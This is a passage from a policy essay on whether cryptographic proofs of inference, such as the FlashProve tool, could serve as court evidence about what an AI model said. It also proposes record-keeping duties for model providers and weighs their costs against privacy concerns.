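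FlashProve would do well on testing, because anyone can run its open-source checkers and researchers have published work on the theory behind such proofs for decades. A false claim should almost never pass, but up to 9.4% of honest first tokens from an ordinary server would fail. That failure rate hardly matters when a provider presents a valid proof, but it would matter a great deal if the user's lawyer argued that a missing proof showed dishonesty. FlashProve would do worst on standards and acceptance, since it is only a month old.

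Whether specialists accept the method would matter most in New York's state courts, where the attorney general would probably bring RAISE Act cases. These courts still use an older test, under which specialists must generally accept a new method before a jury can hear about it. One side's expert could testify that cryptographers accept this family of proofs, and the other side's expert could answer that they have not yet accepted this program.

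Proposed federal Rule 707, which the judiciary published for comment in August 2025, would require machine-generated evidence presented without an expert to meet the same standard as expert testimony. As of December 2026, the rule is not in force, and it could not take effect before December 2027. It would prevent the provider from showing the jury only the checker's "accept" message. If an expert testifies, Rule 702 already applies, so the new rule would change little.

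In most EU countries, judges have more freedom to decide how much weight evidence deserves. EU law also requires courts to presume that a timestamp from an approved supplier shows the right date and time, and that nobody has changed the data since, unless someone proves otherwise. A provider could get such a timestamp for its commitment, but no similar presumption exists for a proof of inference.

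### What the other side could attack

The user's lawyer could begin by challenging the code. In a similar challenge in 2021, a New Jersey appeals court allowed a murder defendant's experts to examine the source code of TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixed DNA samples. FlashProve's code is already public, so the lawyer would not need a court order to examine it.

A British scandal shows the danger of accepting a computer's output too easily. Courts convicted more than 900 people who ran post offices, many on the basis of faulty figures from an accounting system called Horizon. English law presumed that computers were working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the defendants often could not get the records they needed to show a fault.

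In the Pillbox case, the lawyer could question FlashProve's fast checker, and the provider could answer by running the slower one too. Both sides could check the proof on their own computers, so they would probably argue more about the records than the mathematics.

The link between the commitment and the product is easier to attack. Someone has to testify that the commitment was made from the weights that ran the service Pillbox was using that night. If the only witness is the provider's employee, the court still has to take the provider's word. A dated entry in a public register, confirmed by an auditor, would be much more convincing.

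A dishonest provider would probably do best to tamper with the input. If a faulty dosing table in the input caused the bad advice, the provider could remove the table from its log, rerun the model and produce a valid proof that it answers "six". Pillbox's own copy of the request would reveal the change, but only if Pillbox's maker had kept one and the court believed it was genuine.

The lawyer should also check that the expert claims no more than the proof supports. The proof supports the statement "These weights rank 'six' first after this text," but the statement "Our model did not write 'two'" also depends on the live service.

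### The minimum duties that would make proofs usable

A law could remove most of these weaknesses by placing five duties on any large company that runs models for customers, even if it did not train them.

1. **Identify.** Before serving a new version, the provider must publish a timestamped commitment to its weights and state which product it belongs to.
2. **Record.** For each reply, the provider must record the full input, the output, the time, the commitment, and the settings and random numbers used to choose the tokens. It must give the customer a signed receipt containing a hash of this record.
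3. **Retain.** The provider must keep these records for six months, and the weights and commitment files for ten years. Once it learns of a serious incident or a legal claim, it must not delete anything relevant.
4. **Disclose.** Incident reports must include the commitment. If a court or regulator orders it, the provider must hand over the record and show that the weights produce the reply, either with a proof or by letting an independent expert rerun the model.
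5. **Explain.** If the provider cannot do this, it must say why, and the court or regulator may hold a poor explanation against it.

The receipt makes the short retention period workable. Pillbox's maker could keep its own copies of the conversations for ten years and use the receipts to show that nobody had changed them. Any instructions the provider added would have to be kept separately, perhaps as one copy of each version of its system prompt.

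The fourth duty allows a rerun because FlashProve can't handle most real conversations yet, and because rounding can make a genuine reply fail verification. A rule that accepted only proofs would penalise providers for the prototype's limits.

New York could introduce part of this without a new law. The office in charge of the RAISE Act may consider requiring more information after a critical safety incident (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026), and the commitment could be one extra line on the form. California is also revising its approach, and announced next steps on mandatory safety standards in November (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that California's choices will affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. Illinois has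 also passed a law on frontier models (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

### The case for imposing them

The computing and storage would cost little. At $3 an hour for an H100, a commitment to a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick costs about $2, and a single proof made on a court's order costs about 5 cents. The text of a 1,024-token request takes up roughly 5 KB, so a provider with 10 million such requests a day would need about 9 terabytes to keep six months of records. The proof files for one day's replies would take up far more space.

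The duties would be useful even if nobody ever made a proof. Suppose New York receives three incident reports about the same chatbot. If all three list the same commitment, the state can focus on one version. If each lists a different one, retraining is a less likely cause. An expert with the full record and the weights could also rerun the model, even if FlashProve had been abandoned.

Honest companies would also benefit. A provider that published its commitment and issued receipts could more easily show that someone had altered a reply. At present, a provider may have only its own logs, which the other side has little reason to trust.

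### The case against

GPU time is the smallest part of the cost of proofs. A provider would have to build an integer version of each model it serves and keep the proof software up to date, since Anthropic doesn't maintain FlashProve's code. A company like OpenAI could afford the engineers, but a small host with dozens of open models might have to drop some of the models. Customers who want proofs may get them even if no law requires them. 智东西 suggests that FlashProve could help Anthropic win business customers with strict auditing needs.

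Privacy is a stronger objection, because stored conversations can leak and lawyers can demand them in unrelated cases. In May 2025, a judge in the *New York Times*' copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to keep chats it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had asked it to delete. The order remained in place until September. Some businesses pay for services that keep no records, and the second and third duties would make those services illegal.

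A law could reduce this problem by letting customers choose to hold the only copy of the text. The provider would keep just a 32-byte hash. It would have to mix a random number into each hash, because otherwise someone could guess a short message, hash the guess and see whether it matched. But if the customer lost its copy, nobody could investigate the reply.

The strongest argument against requiring proofs is that FlashProve is immature. Its window is too short for most work by AI agents, and a law written around today's version could tie companies to a design that researchers soon replace. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to govern AI while it is running and found that 15 already had commercial technology behind them. But that readiness depended on a cooperative company and users with limited skills, and none of the 20 was adequate against a highly capable state running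 the model.

These objections are much weaker against the other duties. Publishing a commitment exposes no conversations, and adding it to an incident report takes almost no work. Receipts would work with any method of checking, including ones that replace FlashProve. It therefore seems reasonable to require identifiers and receipts now, with an exception that lets privacy-sensitive customers hold their own records, and to let the provider choose between a proof and a rerun.
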